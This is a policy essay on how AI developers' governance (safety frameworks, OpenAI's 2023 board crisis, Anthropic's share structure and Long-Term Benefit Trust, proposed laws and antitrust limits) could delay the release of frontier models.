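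Safety frameworks have changed how companies release models. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached the next safety level, so it applied that level's stricter security and filters. Engineers had to build those protections first, which may have delayed the launch a little.

Anthropic's most important act of restraint was restricting Mythos Preview, which the company said its policy did not require. This suggests that the written rules set a fairly low minimum, and that the leaders' wish to be careful mattered more.

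Outsiders would find it hard to see evidence that a framework had worked. A team that expects a model to fail a test might change the training or abandon the project, and nobody would announce a cancelled launch. Some delays do happen in private. Anthropic delayed pretraining to improve security, and mentioned this only when Axios asked about staff doubts.

Frameworks began to gain some legal force in September 2025, when California passed SB 53. The law required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic was making that much in sales about every eight minutes in August 2026, based on its annualised revenue. A company could also weaken its framework without penalty if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

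### The removal and return of Sam Altman

A board that can dismiss the chief executive can, in principle, stop any launch. OpenAI's board was unusually free to do so because it belonged to a charity with a duty to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned four days later after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

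More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board stepped down and reinstated Altman. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. Microsoft had offered to hire the staff and had a licence to OpenAI's existing technology, so they could have continued much of their work there.

Helen Toner, one of the directors, reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. That might have been true if the collapse had stopped the work. But nearly all the staff were ready to move to Microsoft, so a collapse would mostly have transferred the same people and technology to a company with ordinary shareholders.

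The dispute was not about a particular release. According to OpenAI's summary of an outside review, published in March 2024, the board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Restraint was still part of the background. A month before the dismissal, Toner had co-written a paper, *Decoding Intentions*, which praised Anthropic for delaying its first chatbot and criticised OpenAI's handling of ChatGPT. Altman complained to her about it. Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, which would have left it no chance to delay the release.

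The staff had mixed motives for signing. Many admired Altman, and the board had told them very little about why it had dismissed him. The crisis also threatened their upcoming chance to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Some probably signed because almost everyone around them had.

Staff will therefore not necessarily defeat a board that wants to wait. Many employees might support a board that published alarming test results and asked for three more months, particularly now that so many worry about the speed of development. But a board that overrules a popular chief executive needs to persuade the staff quickly, and OpenAI's directors made little effort to do so.

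Under agreements OpenAI made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, its board's safety and security committee can require safeguards and halt a release. There is no publicly known case of the committee halting one. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change the agreements because its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price.

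### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic divided power among more people before it began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Its sale of shares raised a record $81.3 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The company had set out who would hold which votes in its October prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026):

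| Share class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |
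| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. In late October one seat was empty, and the trustees included Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation. The trustees elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders use their share to choose the other three, two of whom are Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela.

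The founders have far more voting power than their ownership stake would give them. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each owns about 240 million shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. Each founder therefore owns about 1.4%, and all seven together own about 10%. Wise (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of them can decide how the special share is voted. If they can't reach a majority, it is voted the way the public investors vote. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

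This protects Anthropic's restraint well against impatient investors, because even if every public shareholder wanted to launch a withheld model, they could not elect any director against the founders' wishes. Anthropic also warns investors in its prospectus that it may make decisions that conflict with their financial interests, according to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). As an example of its priorities, Anthropic cites its decision not to develop image and video generators, although they would have been commercially attractive.

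Investors still have some influence because Anthropic will need more of their money, and a falling share price makes it harder to keep staff whose pay depends on the shares. The company is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against its stated purpose and the interests of people it affects. Under Delaware law, however, only stockholders who own enough shares can sue to enforce this duty. Being harmed by a reckless launch would not by itself give someone the right to bring such a suit. Berkeley Law professor Gadinis (2026) argued that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery".

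The founders' control is less helpful if they are the ones who want to launch. The trust's directors would then have to resist them, and the trust has not always had its full majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four directors resigned in May 2026 and that the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others, and the chief executive, Amodei, could break most ties. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 during that period. There is no sign that the two groups disagreed about whether the safeguards were ready, but if they had, Amodei could have settled the question himself.

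### When can founders and employees overrule the trust?

Critics have long suspected that the trust has little real power. Its lawyers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees' consent on some matters, and that the required majority would rise over time. They called the trust "a kind of modest experiment". *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published its terms. loops found no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation before the share sale and inferred that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

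Under the new share structure, the founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The prospectus limits employees' votes to "certain limited matters", which *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes as specified protections. So the override seems to apply to changes in how Anthropic governs itself, such as the trust's own powers, and not to everyday business. Managers decide whether to release a model under the board's supervision, without a stockholder vote.

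If the founders wanted to launch a model and the trust's four directors refused, the founders could not use their 50.1% of general votes to replace them. They could try to persuade the directors, or persuade the employees to join them in changing the trust's powers.

This gives staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's employees had in November 2023. Employees who were frustrated or worried about their shares could help the founders remove the people insisting on the delay, while those who thought the model was dangerous could vote no without having to resign or sign an open letter. About a tenth of Anthropic's staff had signed "Pacing the Frontier", but nobody knows how the rest would vote.

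The formal rules may matter less than who can persuade or replace whom. An addition to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* made this point after OpenAI's crisis, warning against assuming that actual power matches "what's on paper". If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, Anthropic's staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did, and competitors would gladly hire them.

### Did the trustees limit Mythos Preview?

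The trustees reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the rollout of Claude Mythos Preview. If so, they were giving advice, because Popular AI reports that the prospectus gives them no authority over strategy or day-to-day management. They exert influence by choosing directors and offering opinions. According to loops, Anthropic must also notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which would give the trustees time to object through the directors they chose.

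The report is plausible but is weak evidence of the trust's strength. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's managers wanted a general release in April and gave way. They had found the model's hacking abilities themselves, and they organised the restricted programme. Stronger evidence would be a case in which Amodei wanted to launch and the directors appointed by the trustees made him wait.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. None of the four trustees in October was known mainly for research on controlling AI, although Richard Fontaine is an expert on national security and Christopher Stubbs advises the government on it. Trustees with this background might be better at noticing conflicts of interest than at judging a disputed technical test. They can hire experts, and so can the board, which has its own safety and risk committee.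 In late October, its members were the chief executive of a drug company and a former White House official, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

### Why rules for everyone would help

No board can control what a competitor does or whom it hires. Rules that bind several companies can affect both.

The engineer in the earlier example leaves for a start-up where success would be worth $60 million to her. A rule that made the start-up meet the same safety conditions as her employer would delay its launch and reduce what she could expect to gain. If success were then worth less than $50 million to her, she would stay at her current pay.

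A rule also reduces the number of competitors who might launch first. In the earlier example of four competitors, a rule that holds back three of them cuts the chance of a launch within six months from about 86% to about 39%. If the fourth takes 24 months on average instead of 12, the chance falls to about 22%. Even a rule with gaps can therefore delay a rival launch by a useful amount of time, as long as it covers the fastest companies.

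Each company would also have less reason to launch early out of fear. If OpenAI had known in 2022 that every competitor had to complete the same tests and publish their start dates, the rumours about Anthropic's chatbot would have mattered much less. This works only if companies believe their competitors are obeying the rule, so inspection is as important as the rule itself.

### Amodei's proposals

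In November 2026 Amodei proposed a law for the leading AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

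The waiting period is unusual because it covers internal use. A rule that applies only to releases would let a company keep its best model private and use it to race ahead. Amodei's proposal would require the company to study the model before using it this way. If a new generation normally takes six months to develop, a wait of 60 to 90 days would make development a third to a half longer, unless staff could do other useful work in the meantime. Few engineers would resign over a wait that long, particularly if every likely employer had the same rule.

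Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept evaluators inside the company without waiting for others, but would not slow development alone. Critics can fairly ask why a company that thinks slowing down is necessary won't start. *What could be more topical on the EAF* argues that fundraising and competition drive the company's decisions more than its formal safeguards do. Amodei would presumably answer, as Kaplan did, that stopping alone only changes who builds the technology. That answer is reasonable if competitors are close behind, but weaker if Anthropic has a long lead.

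David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that large companies would use the law to protect themselves from competition. The objection has some merit, because Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a small company can. But the waiting period would most burden the company with the strongest model and give its competitors time to catch up, which a market leader would not normally want. The objection would be stronger if the law also applied to small developers.

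Another objection is that officials could use the power to block training to target companies they dislike. The June 2026 order against Anthropic had already raised that suspicion. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal would at least be harder to abuse than a sudden order, and companies will be exposed to sudden orders whether or not Congress passes such a law.

### The White House accord

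For now, the main arrangement between the leading American developers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as Arnold & Porter explain in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies will therefore have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due.

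Auditors could make safety frameworks more credible by checking whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether its safeguards work. They might also give uneasy employees someone to talk to before they consider leaving or leaking. But the commitments announced so far concern how companies supervise themselves and do not oblige anyone to delay a launch. A company that missed the deadline would mainly risk embarrassment and the administration's displeasure.

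### Who would escape the rules?

Start-ups are the most obvious gap, because lawmakers usually try to spare them. California's SB 53 applied its strictest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Safe Superintelligence has raised billions of dollars but has no revenue. An engineer who left a large company to rebuild a shelved system could spend years and a great deal of investors' money while staying below such a threshold.

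A threshold based on computing power would catch a rich start-up sooner. It would need regular revision, because the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling. It would miss dangerous models if set too high and cover students and university laboratories if set too low.

Open-weight developers are harder to regulate. Many of the strongest are Chinese, so an American law would not bind them directly, and no government can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Critics conclude that slowing American companies would just let Chinese ones catch up.

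A delay still gives defenders time to prepare if it is shorter than the time open models take to catch up. This argument justifies delays of a few months but not of several years. For a longer delay, the United States would need an agreement with China, or some way of keeping advanced chips from developers who ignored the rules. "Pacing the Frontier" asked for an international effort partly for this reason.

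### Could slowing down together be illegal?

Competitors who agree to limit what they sell can break antitrust law, even if they mean well. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

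The subscribers will have difficulty proving their case if public statements are their only evidence. American courts require evidence of an actual agreement, and companies can act alike without having made one. The law also generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for regulation, even regulation that would benefit them. Developers therefore take much less legal risk by calling for a law than by privately agreeing to postpone a model.

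A private agreement between AI companies would be legally risky even with a good safety argument. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering could endanger the public, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies could try to distinguish their case by agreeing on tests rather than prices or launch dates, but they would probably want official approval before relying on that distinction.

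The law also prevents a company that has shelved a dangerous system from limiting departures by getting competitors to promise not to hire the people who built it. In the 2000s, Google, Apple and several other firms had agreements not to recruit one another's staff. The Justice Department took action against them in 2010, and four of the firms later paid $415 million to settle employees' claims.

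Most antitrust experts who answered a business group's question in November opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). An exemption could easily cover more than safety, since companies allowed to discuss when to launch could also discuss how to avoid competing. Regulators could use guidance to tell companies which conversations are allowed, such as sharing test results or warning one another about an attack. Guidance would not let companies agree to hold back a model together, so the government would still have to set that rule.
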